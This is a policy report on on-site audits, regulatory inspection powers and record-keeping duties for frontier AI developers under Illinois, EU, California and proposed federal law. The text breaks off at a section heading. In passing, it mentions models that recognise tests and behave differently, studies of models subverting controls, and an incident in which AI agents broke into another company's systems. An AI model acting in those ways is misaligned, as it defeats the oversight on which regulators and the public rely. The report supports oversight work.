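# Mandatory on-site audits and record-keeping duties for frontier AI developers

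## What is an on-site audit of an AI developer, and why would a law require one?

In an on-site audit of an AI developer, outsiders work at the company's premises or inside its internal computer systems. They compare what the company does with what it claims and with what a standard or a law requires, and they write a report. They read internal documents, question staff and examine models that the public cannot use. Bank supervisors have long worked this way, but the practice is new in AI. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators had no more access to a model than an ordinary customer. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI companies, voluntarily began to let small outside teams work in their offices. Lawmakers, especially in California, are now considering whether to require such access.

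Few companies are affected. US state laws define a frontier developer as a company that trains AI models using more than 10^26 operations, meaning individual additions and multiplications. Those with revenue above $500 million a year are large frontier developers and have the heaviest duties. The computing threshold will become outdated. No existing model had reached it when Schuett (2023) discussed it in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. Brundage and colleagues prefer to define the frontier by ability, as every general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best, because ability tracks danger more closely than computing power does. But a regulator can count operations far more easily than it can rank abilities.

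### Audit, inspection, evaluation and certification

People in the field use these four words loosely, and the differences matter once a law attaches duties to them.

An audit checks something against criteria fixed beforehand. Schuett gives the example of accounting, where a firm such as KPMG or EY checks whether a company's financial statement follows a recognised standard. The closest equivalent in AI so far comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, which reviewed a report Anthropic had written about the risks of its own models. Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal material, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. The criteria for such work are still underdeveloped. Auditors often use the developer's own safety framework, the written rules by which it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. A duty to adopt such a framework recurs across the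 American and foreign measures compared in CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. An auditor who holds a company to its own framework can find that the company broke its rules, but has little ground to object that the rules were weak.

An inspection is a visit or a demand for evidence that a public authority makes using its legal powers. Regulators place examiners inside large banks to spot dangerous risk-taking in time, and the bank has no say in whether they come. Clubic's article *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic has compared its outside evaluators to these examiners, while admitting that the parallel is imperfect. One difference is that Anthropic invited its evaluators.

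An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. METR, for instance, has given Anthropic's Claude models a range of software tasks to estimate how long a task they can manage. An audit may include such tests, but testing the finished model leaves a lot out. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists what such tests miss. Some of the worst risks may arise while the company is using a model internally, long before release. Others depend on the procedures around the model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs. A model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, was preparing to offer embedded evaluators when it published this, so it had an interest in the conclusion. The argument still holds, because a model's answers can't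 show whether staff read the monitoring alerts.

Certification is a pass-or-fail judgment. Underwriters Laboratories, for example, tests consumer products and lets those that pass carry its mark. Manufacturers pay for this because buyers avoid goods without it. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 made some certification compulsory in American aviation. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a similar system for frontier AI, in which a public agency would approve models in advance and send auditors to large data centres, randomly or routinely, to catch undeclared training runs.

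In an on-site audit or inspection, an outsider goes inside the company. The visit may last two days or several months. A visitor who stays for months is an embedded evaluator, with access close to an employee's. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR staff now have office space, company hardware and internal accounts at Anthropic. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for a team of six from Apollo to spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for deception and similar behaviour.

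### The information gap, and four instruments against it

The information gap is what the developer knows about its models and conduct that the regulator or auditor does not. Part of it is tacit know-how, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) notes is hard to pass on even where the law requires disclosure. The gap is widest for models that a company uses only in-house. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), regulators cannot independently find out which such systems exist, what they can do or how the company uses them.

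Lawmakers have four instruments for narrowing the gap: site visits, records, reports and compliance assurances. Records are documents the company keeps whether or not anyone asks for them, such as logs, test results and minutes of decisions. Reports are documents it sends out, such as the confidential quarterly summaries that the California and New York laws require from large frontier developers on their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A compliance assurance is a statement, signed by the developer or an auditor, that the company has met stated duties. It includes the signer's degree of confidence.

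None of the four works well alone. Without records, an inspector can see only what happens on the day of the visit. If a training run ended in March, an inspector who arrives in June can study only what the company logged. Outside researchers had this problem when they investigated how OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, in July 2026. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of three visits, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. If no inspector checks the records, a company can keep them carelessly or selectively for years before anyone notices.

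Developers write their reports from their own records, and these reports are useful mainly because they show an inspector where to look. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* observes that an incident report covers a failure but leaves out the ordinary operations that preceded it. A regulator who never visits also cannot learn about incidents that nobody reported. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) treats reports as the way to overcome the information gap between industry and government. Reports do narrow that gap, provided someone compares at least a few of them with the underlying logs.

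A compliance assurance depends on the other measures because it is only as reliable as the evidence the signatory examined. Brundage and colleagues accordingly grade audits by how little the auditor relies on the company's word. The assurance also supports enforcement. Inspectors cannot check everything, but a signed statement that later proves false gives the regulator a specific wrong to punish and an identified signatory.

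### Why voluntary access may not be enough

The main argument for a legal duty is that a company can narrow or withdraw access it grants voluntarily. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the assessors as METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

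Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and that by OpenAI's own account METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. That may well be true, but nobody outside the company could hold it to what Altman had promised.

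Anthropic has gone further, giving METR access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own. Customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models remain off limits, and evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need its approval to publish. The terms have also shifted quickly, and could presumably worsen as fast as they improved. Two people told Reuters, in a story The Indian Express ran as *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October Anthropic's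 position had apparently softened. Anthropic disputes that this describes all of its discussions.

Dependence on an invitation also affects what evaluators write. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, stood by their findings and praised the access they had eventually received. But they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting and redacting the report. This admission is probably the best evidence for a legal right of entry. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* reproduces an earlier statement in which METR called its early work with the companies informal and asked for formal arrangements and access commitments.

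A voluntary scheme also reaches only the developers who volunteer. Audits take money and time, and Brundage and colleagues warn that if only careful developers submit to them, those developers will fall behind while the public remains exposed to the rest. Underwriters Laboratories shows that a voluntary system can last for decades where customers insist on the safety mark, and Brundage and colleagues hope that insurers and government purchasers will put similar pressure on AI companies. But people who buy a toaster have reason to insist on the mark because a faulty one could burn their own kitchen, whereas much of the harm from a frontier model could fall on people who never bought anything from its developer and so have no purchase to withhold.

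### The risk of legislating too early

The best argument against a legal duty concerns timing, a problem that a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, calls an "evidence dilemma". Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that because AI changes so fast, a government that acts too soon may entrench ineffective policies, while one that waits may leave society open to serious harm.

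A law that requires audits could lock in inadequate methods. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. If a law had made this test compulsory in 2024, it would have committed companies and inspectors to a method that, on Apollo's account, could not have caught the trouble behind the Hugging Face incident, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Early drafts of the EU's AI Act had a similar problem, since they left out foundation models, the general-purpose models on which most current AI products rest. Today's methods are still immature. Brundage and colleagues, who want audits to spread quickly, concede that nobody can yet perform an audit that would rule out serious deception by the company, and that an accurate finding may become misleading within days or weeks. They also worry that auditing could become a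 formality. Companies object that evaluators might take trade secrets to a rival.

"Trust but verify" is the way out that the Carnegie report recommends. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) first outlined this approach to governing frontier AI, under an old proverb's name, and California's frontier AI law of 2025, known as SB 53, puts it into practice. The state trusts developers, who have most of the expertise, to design their own safety measures and to disclose the evidence behind them. Public bodies then get powers to verify what the companies claim. What they learn feeds into later and better-informed rules, so that the law produces the evidence whose absence made legislating hazardous in the first place. (One of the Carnegie report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers OpenAI.)

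So far California has relied more on trusting AI developers than on checking what they do. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without a requirement for third-party verification, the state would risk enforcing SB 53 only in egregious cases. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues defend the law as a first step but agree that California needs a stronger system of assessment. Illinois has since included an audit requirement in its own law. On 18 November 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, published recommendations that would require companies to submit to independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). Wiblin notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that none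 of the recommendations are law yet; the legislature returns on 7 December.

The evidence dilemma is much more serious for some duties than for others. A statute that prescribes particular tests may well be out of date within a year, but one that requires developers to keep records and admit inspectors, and protects the auditor's right to publish, leaves the method open, so regulators can revise the tests as the science improves. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) takes a compatible view of reporting duties, arguing that lawmakers can make them quite specific because the kinds of information governments need are relatively clear. Waiting also does little to resolve the dilemma over access, since outsiders learn how to audit a frontier developer mostly by auditing one.

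### Who takes part

The developer holds the evidence about a model's safety, and its own employees judge whether the model is safe enough to release. The company wants to release the model and competes on speed, so any delay puts it at a disadvantage.

There are still few private auditors. Most are research nonprofits, though commercial firms such as Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, have recently joined them. They rely on developers for access and sometimes for money. California recently passed two laws on private AI auditing. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organizations, which are private bodies that assess AI models and systems. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

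Regulators have legal power but usually too few specialists. According to TNW (2026), the EU has tried to make up for the shortage with a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whose formal alert about a dangerous model activates the European Commission's powers of investigation. Brundage and colleagues would prefer private bodies to do most of the auditing, with governments accrediting and supervising them, because governments struggle to recruit and keep the experts needed. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that would do the auditing.

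Under most proposals, the full audit report goes to the company's board and perhaps to a regulator. The public, which lives with the results, sees only a summary or a redacted version.

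## Which laws let outsiders in, and what may they do there?

No AI statute in force clearly entitles public officials to enter and inspect a frontier developer's offices. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to hire a private auditor. The European Commission can already demand documents and access to a model, but it does so remotely. California's governor wants state-licensed verifiers to check developers continuously, and a bill in Congress would require something similar of the very largest companies. If an American legislature wanted to send government inspectors instead, it would also have to comply with the Constitution, which restricts surprise inspections of businesses.

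### Illinois: a private auditor, on the developer's terms

Illinois has gone furthest of the American states that have legislated on frontier AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Public Act 104-0538) requires every large frontier developer to hire a third party each year to audit its compliance. The duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first counts as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

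The auditor checks compliance only with Section 10 of the Act, which requires the developer to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, and make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Illinois defines catastrophic risk, roughly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The compulsory audit does not directly cover the duty to report critical safety incidents (Section 15) or the protection of whistleblowers (Section 20). An auditor could still examine how the company identifies and responds to incidents, because the framework must describe this, but is not obliged to check whether the company reported an incident to the state on time.

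The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever it has published under the Act. This gives generous access to documents, since an ordinary reading of "materials" covers logs, test results and meeting minutes. The Act doesn't mention interviews with engineers or logins to unreleased models, so whether "materials" covers them is open to argument. The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, is more explicit about the annual audits it imposes on the largest platforms. Its Article 37 requires a platform to give its auditors access to data and premises and to answer their oral or written questions.

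The Illinois Act treats on-site review as a protection for the developer. The company may insist that the auditor read material on its premises, and it may restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of documents. The restrictions must serve to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety, but the Act sets no other limit on how strict they may be. These concerns are real, because a full set of safety tests could show an attacker how to get around a model's safeguards. But an auditor who can't take notes will struggle to compare what she reads in March with what she reads in May, and will have little evidence to offer if the company later disputes her findings.

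The Act also doesn't appoint anyone to settle disputes over access. The state's Attorney General can sue a company that fails to have the required audit performed, and could argue that an audit without enough evidence doesn't qualify. But the Act doesn't list refusing a particular document, by itself, as a punishable failure. The auditor's best recourse is probably the report, which must describe the audit's methods and the nature of the information reviewed. The auditor can use that description to record what the company withheld.

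Under the Illinois statute, state officials receive only redacted versions of the report, although some law firms have told clients in summaries that officials will receive it in full. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and must send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the state's emergency management agency, which administers the Act. If either office asks for access to the report, the developer must give it a version "with redactions". The developer makes those redactions itself, on grounds much like those for restricting the auditor, and must describe and justify them as far as secrecy allows.

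The confusion probably comes from a later clause, which exempts any unredacted audit report the state holds from freedom-of-information requests. This clause keeps secret any report the state obtains by other means, such as during a lawsuit, but does not itself entitle the state to one.

The Act does not give Illinois officials themselves the power to enter a developer's premises. From 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, and the statement must name a contact person for official inquiries. An official worried by a passage next to a redacted paragraph can write to the contact person or ask the Attorney General to go to court.

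### The European Union: documents, interfaces and source code

The EU's AI Act of 2024 relies on a public authority instead of a hired auditor. It gives the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, sole power to supervise the providers of general-purpose AI models. The Commission has been able to enforce those providers' duties since 2 August 2026. The heaviest duties concern models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. That threshold is a tenth of the one in the American state laws.

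Three articles set out the Commission's powers. Under Article 91, it can demand the documentation that providers must already draw up, on matters such as how they trained and tested the model, and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The demand must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model if the answers prove insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the EU's scientific panel. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation, and can require access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API lets one program send requests to another, and normally gives only black-box access. Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask a provider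 to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

None of these articles mentions premises. The phrase about further technical means could be read broadly, perhaps to include white-box access or a supervised session on the company's own machines. It would be harder to read it as permission to enter an office, because EU lawmakers spell out powers of entry when they want to grant them.

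Article 69 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets European Commission officials inspect very large online platforms and search engines on site. They may enter any premises, land or vehicle, examine books and records in any medium, take copies, and seal rooms or files for as long as the inspection needs. They may also require the company to explain its algorithms and data handling, and may question any member of staff. If the company resists, the member state must help the inspectors, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's approval, the judge checks that the Commission's decision is authentic and that the proposed force is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not question whether the inspection was needed.

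Under Article 75 of the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the AI Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority over an AI system if the same company makes both the system and the model it is built on, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. A 2019 EU regulation allows such authorities to carry out unannounced on-site inspections and enter business premises. But legislators wrote that regulation mainly for national inspectors of physical products, and the AI Office would be using these powers to check compliance with the duties that apply to the system. It is far from clear to what extent it could also use them to examine the training of the underlying model.

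European data protection authorities can also demand entry to a company's premises under the General Data Protection Regulation, but only to check how the company handles personal data.

The EU's lack of a clear power of entry matters less because most frontier developers have their laboratories in the United States, where EU officials have no authority to enter buildings. The Commission would gain little from searching a sales office in Dublin. Developers can still provide documents and model access from abroad. The AI Act also requires most providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it, who keeps a copy of the technical documentation and supplies it on request.

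The Commission lacks a way to find things it did not know to ask for. An official who writes a request from Brussels must already suspect that a certain test, log or incident exists, while someone who can talk to staff may hear of it by chance. The AI Office can hold what the Act calls a "structured dialogue" with a provider about its internal testing and safeguards before demanding access to a model, but the company decides whom to send. The Act also leaves a gap for models that never reach the market. According to its preamble, the duties on models do not apply to a company's own model used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer that used an unreleased model only to speed up its own research could argue that the Commission has no right to examine it.

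### California: from a vetoed audit to verifiers inside the laboratory

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most powerful models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. The Attorney General could have obtained the unredacted audit report on request, according to the bill text on LegiPlex, a website that tracks legislation. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. Committee staff at the California State Assembly described its successor, SB 53, as a narrower, "light-touch" bill that would hold developers to account through transparency. A July 2025 amendment added independent audits to SB 53, starting in 2030, but the bill's backers dropped them to address opponents' concerns, according to a later Assembly analysis.

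An early version of New York's RAISE Act also required annual third-party audits, but the law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed does not. The Illinois audit clause closely resembles the one in SB 1047. Both require an assessment of internal controls and the lead auditor's signature. The Illinois clause's main omission is the Attorney General's right to the full report.

Newsom returned to the subject after the attack on Hugging Face, signing California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September. It gave a state agency until 16 November to report on the feasibility and likely effect of several changes to the law. The first would require every large frontier developer to embed independent verification organizations "onsite in their labs to conduct periodic audits and evaluations". Another would require independent verification of the safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments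 that companies file, under standards that one of these organizations had found adequate.

The order asked for advice but did not give outsiders access, and its closing paragraph disclaims any intention to create enforceable rights. The press release, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026), went a little further and described requiring third parties to write companies' safety plans, whereas the order asks only about verifying them. The difference matters because a third party that verified a plan it had written would be checking its own work.

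SB 813 and AB 1405, the two AI auditing laws Newsom had signed nine days earlier, do not require developers to be audited either. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that an audit may still help a company limit its legal liability.

The agency met its deadline. Its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 16 November and Newsom presented it two days later, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The state would set minimum standards of safety, security and transparency for large developers. Licensed verification organizations would turn those standards into tests, assess the companies continuously and pass their findings to the regulator unredacted. Illinois officials, by contrast, will see only what the developer chooses not to redact.

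How much access the verifiers would get is less certain. UA.News describes "sufficient access to the models", while Wiblin, who supports the plan, describes full access to the people and information they need. A company's lawyers could use the difference between those descriptions to argue for narrower access.

The official summary, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), does not mention stationing verifiers on site, which was the first item in the order. Neither Wiblin nor Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) lists it among the recommendations. The drafters may have dropped the idea or thought that continuous assessment implied it. A verifier could do much of that assessment remotely, so the legislature will have to decide whether to require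 verifiers on site.

OpenAI's voluntary scheme suggests why the bill should specify access to people as well as to models. Boise State Public Radio reports that if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Few employees with doubts about a safety test would come forward under that rule, and a right to "sufficient access to the models" would not change it.

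According to Wiblin, one recommendation in California's plan would put the burden on the developer to prove that it complies. If it could not, a court could make proof of compliance a condition of developing further models. The developer would then have its own reason to share evidence with auditors, because missing evidence would count against it, whereas under the Illinois Act an auditor who is refused material has to argue that it is reasonably necessary.

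None of this is binding yet. In a written statement quoted by Jefferson Public Radio, the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, said he would move quickly with the legislature on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Wiblin notes that Becerra has also spoken in favour of independent verification. Timing is a further obstacle, because a law passed by the ordinary route in 2027 would take effect only in January 2028, the month the Illinois audits begin. An urgency measure would apply as soon as the governor signed it, but it needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. A bill passed in a special session needs only a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends.

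### Washington: a pledge and a stalled bill

The federal government has no power to make a frontier developer admit an AI auditor. Its testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examines models under voluntary agreements with the companies (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*).

The accord that President Trump announced at the White House at the end of September 2026 did not change this. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it and pledged, among other things, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. The pledge is voluntary, and a company can keep it by hiring an evaluator and showing it very little. The document also signalled that no regulation would follow for now.

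A more demanding bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), is before Congress. Its name stands for Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. They then split it into separate bills because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The draft's safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

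The bill's duties grow with the size of the company, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the opinion newsletter amuse on X. Large developers would publish a safety framework and undergo an annual independent audit of whether they follow it, much as in Illinois. Very large developers would also have to hire a licensed verification organization for ongoing assessment. A developer counts as very large if it has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months.

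The licensed organization would have a harder task than the annual auditor. It would judge whether the company's framework, if followed as written, is adequate to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, including risk from models the company uses only internally. It could therefore object to the framework itself at the companies where weak rules could do the most harm.

The Department of Commerce would license the verifiers, and Fathom (2026) adds that the government could revoke the licence of one whose work failed in practice. Fathom is a nonprofit that developed the model of licensed verifiers and campaigns for it, so its one reservation about the bill is more informative than its praise. It wants the government to have more ways of making companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". If a verifier reported that a framework was inadequate before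 any disaster was in sight, the government might have few means of acting on the report.

Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat who helps lead the House's work on AI, favors a different approach from the sponsors'. He argues that third-party audits alone are not enough and wants the government itself to review the most advanced models. His proposal is the closest of these to inspection in the strict sense.

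By mid-September the FRONTIER Act was pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined package might reach a vote in December. Outside audits are among the less contested parts. Saxena quotes another representative, Sam Liccardo, as saying that both the large developers and the safety advocates support them.

The dispute is mostly about state laws. The June draft would override state laws on how companies build models. The override would last three years unless Congress renewed it. Trahan's office told Saxena that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would become federal matters. If Congress passed such a rule in 2027, it could override Illinois's audit requirement before anyone had carried out an audit. Wiblin's contacts in Washington think Congress is very unlikely to pass one in the current session.

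Illinois's Act allows state officials to designate an equivalent federal law, and a developer that declares it will follow that law then counts as complying with the state's. The federal law must require independent audits at least roughly as strict as the state's, and those audits must also cover incident reporting, which the state's compulsory audit does not.

| Measure | Who looks | Status | What they may see, and where |
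|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Public Act 104-0538 | A private auditor hired by the developer | Law; audits from 1 January 2028 | Materials "reasonably necessary", unredacted; on the premises if the developer insists |
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 to 93 | The European Commission and experts it appoints | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | Documents, information, the model and its source code; no mention of premises |
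| EU Digital Services Act, Article 69 | Commission officials | Law since 2022, for very large platforms and search engines only | Premises, records, algorithms and staff |
| California's recommendations | Verifiers licensed by the state | Not yet law | Models, people and information at every stage; on-site presence undecided |
| White House accord | An auditor or evaluator the company works with | Voluntary, since September 2026 | Whatever the company agrees to show |
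| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | An annual auditor and, at very large developers, a licensed verifier | In committee in September 2026 | Whether the developer follows its framework and, at very large developers, whether the framework is adequate |

### What the Constitution allows an American inspector to do

The American measures all rely on private auditors or verifiers, which avoids some constitutional difficulty. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable government searches of business premises as well as homes.

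In the leading case, *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that part of a federal workplace-safety statute was unconstitutional because it allowed inspections without a warrant. In 1975, an inspector had asked to see the working areas of Barlow's, Inc., an electrical and plumbing firm in Pocatello, Idaho. Nobody had complained about the firm; it had come up in the agency's selection process. The owner, Bill Barlow, refused to let the inspector in without a warrant.

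The decision is less of an obstacle than it sounds. Officials can get a warrant for a safety inspection by showing that they chose the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria, without showing that it has probably broken the law. Writing such a plan takes some care when an agency has thousands of workplaces to choose from, but there are so few frontier developers that a regulator could plan to visit every one of them each quarter. The visits can still be a surprise, because a judge can issue the warrant without first hearing from the company.

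Some industries do not get even this protection. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Court upheld a warrantless police inspection of a Brooklyn junkyard that dismantled cars, reasoning that the owner of a business in a "closely regulated" industry can expect little privacy from inspectors. Even in such an industry, the government must have a substantial interest in regulation, warrantless inspections must be necessary to that regulation, and the statute must substitute for a warrant by telling owners what to expect and limiting inspectors in time, place and scope.

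Whether frontier AI would count as closely regulated is an open question, and the precedents support both answers. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court said it had put only four industries in this class: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. It refused to add hotels because nothing inherent in running one poses a clear and significant risk to public welfare, and because ordinary licensing and hygiene rules did not amount to close regulation.

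A state could argue that frontier AI is dangerous enough to meet the test that hotels failed, since the state's own statute refers to 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. Being new need not disqualify the industry either. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about mines, the Court observed that if only long-regulated industries qualified, a new and dangerous one such as nuclear power never could.

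A court would probably find that frontier developers in the United States are currently regulated too lightly to fall under the exception to the warrant requirement. Mine operators and gun dealers work under detailed binding rules about how to conduct their business, whereas frontier developers mostly have to write and publish their own rules and report on how they have followed them. Binding state standards like those California is considering would strengthen the case for applying the exception, as would the Illinois requirement of a current disclosure statement. But after *Patel*, a legislature would be rash to rely on the exception when a warrant based on a neutral plan is so easy to obtain.

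*Patel* matters even more for records. Los Angeles required hotels to keep a register of guests and show it to any police officer on demand, and a hotelier who refused could go to jail. The Court left the record-keeping duty in place but struck down the on-demand inspection, because the hotelier had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before being punished for refusing. The review can be modest. An official can serve an administrative subpoena, a written demand that needs no judge's approval in advance, and the business can then ask a judge to quash it.

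A state can therefore order an AI developer to keep its training logs, and can punish it for failing to. But an inspector probably cannot demand the logs on the spot, under threat of a fine, unless the law provides for a quick review first. The review could cause a harmful delay, since a finding about a frontier model may go stale within weeks. Lawmakers can limit the harm by setting a deadline of days for the review and forbidding the company to delete anything in the meantime. The *Patel* majority similarly noted that an officer who feared tampering could guard the register until the hearing.

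None of these cases concerned an inspector who stays for months, and warrants suit time-limited visits. Nuclear plants house resident federal inspectors under the terms of their operating licences, but neither Illinois nor California requires AI developers to hold such a licence.

The Fourth Amendment can apply to private verifiers too. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Court treated drug tests by private railway companies as government searches because federal rules required some of the tests and strongly encouraged the rest. A verifier that California had licensed and perhaps assigned, and that passed everything it found to the regulator, would look much more like a government inspector than an auditor chosen and hired by an Illinois developer would. A company could ask a court to decide whether the verifier's access was reasonable. The access could still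 be lawful. The Court upheld the tests in *Skinner* because impaired train crews endanger the public.

Wiblin expects companies to challenge California's plan mainly on the grounds of free speech, the state's reach beyond its borders and the fairness of the shutdown procedure. A company that objected to a verifier reading its staff's messages would also have reason to claim that this was an unreasonable search.

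## What records must developers keep, and what must they report?

A law can require a developer to create a record, keep it for a set time, and hand it over. The American state laws on frontier AI mostly require developers to publish or submit documents. They contain few rules about the logs, test results and minutes behind those documents, which are the records an inspector needs most. The EU's rules go further on creating and keeping records, though the European Commission sees many of them only on request.

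### Creating a record

The main document the state laws require a developer to write is a safety framework. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, a large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a framework covering ten subjects. These include the thresholds at which a model's abilities count as dangerous, the safeguards that apply at those thresholds, the protection of unreleased model weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model behaves) and the risks from models the company uses in-house. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

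The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, lists the same ten subjects, as does the Illinois Act. New York requires the company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, whereas California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. The framework duty in Illinois begins in 2028.

Developers must also publish a transparency report with each new model. For most frontier developers, this is a short document with the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. Large frontier developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The Illinois General Assembly added a requirement that these summaries be machine-readable, so that others can check the claims more easily.

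None of this determines what evidence the company creates along the way. No state law requires a developer to keep minutes of the meeting at which it approves a release, or to log a test in enough detail for somebody else to repeat it. The RAISE Act, as passed by New York's legislature in June 2025, would have required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate them, and to keep that record for as long as the model was in use plus five years. California's vetoed SB 1047 had a similar clause. In 2026, before the RAISE Act took effect, New York's legislature replaced its text with one that closely follows SB 53 and omits the testing record.

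A company can still bind itself, because the commitments in a published framework are legally binding in California, as Kodama and Chen (2026) point out in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff. A developer that promises in its framework to log every safety test must therefore do so, which gives a cautious company a reason to promise less.

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to draw up technical documentation and keep it up to date. The documentation covers the model's architecture and size, how the provider trained it, the data, and the computing power and energy used. If the model carries systemic risk, the provider must also describe how it evaluated the model and what it found.

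The Code of Practice for general-purpose models explains how a company can comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter, while Meta declined and must show compliance some other way. The chapter commits signatories to tracking their key decisions in assessing and reducing risk, which is the closest any of these regimes comes to requiring companies to record why they released a model.

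### Keeping it

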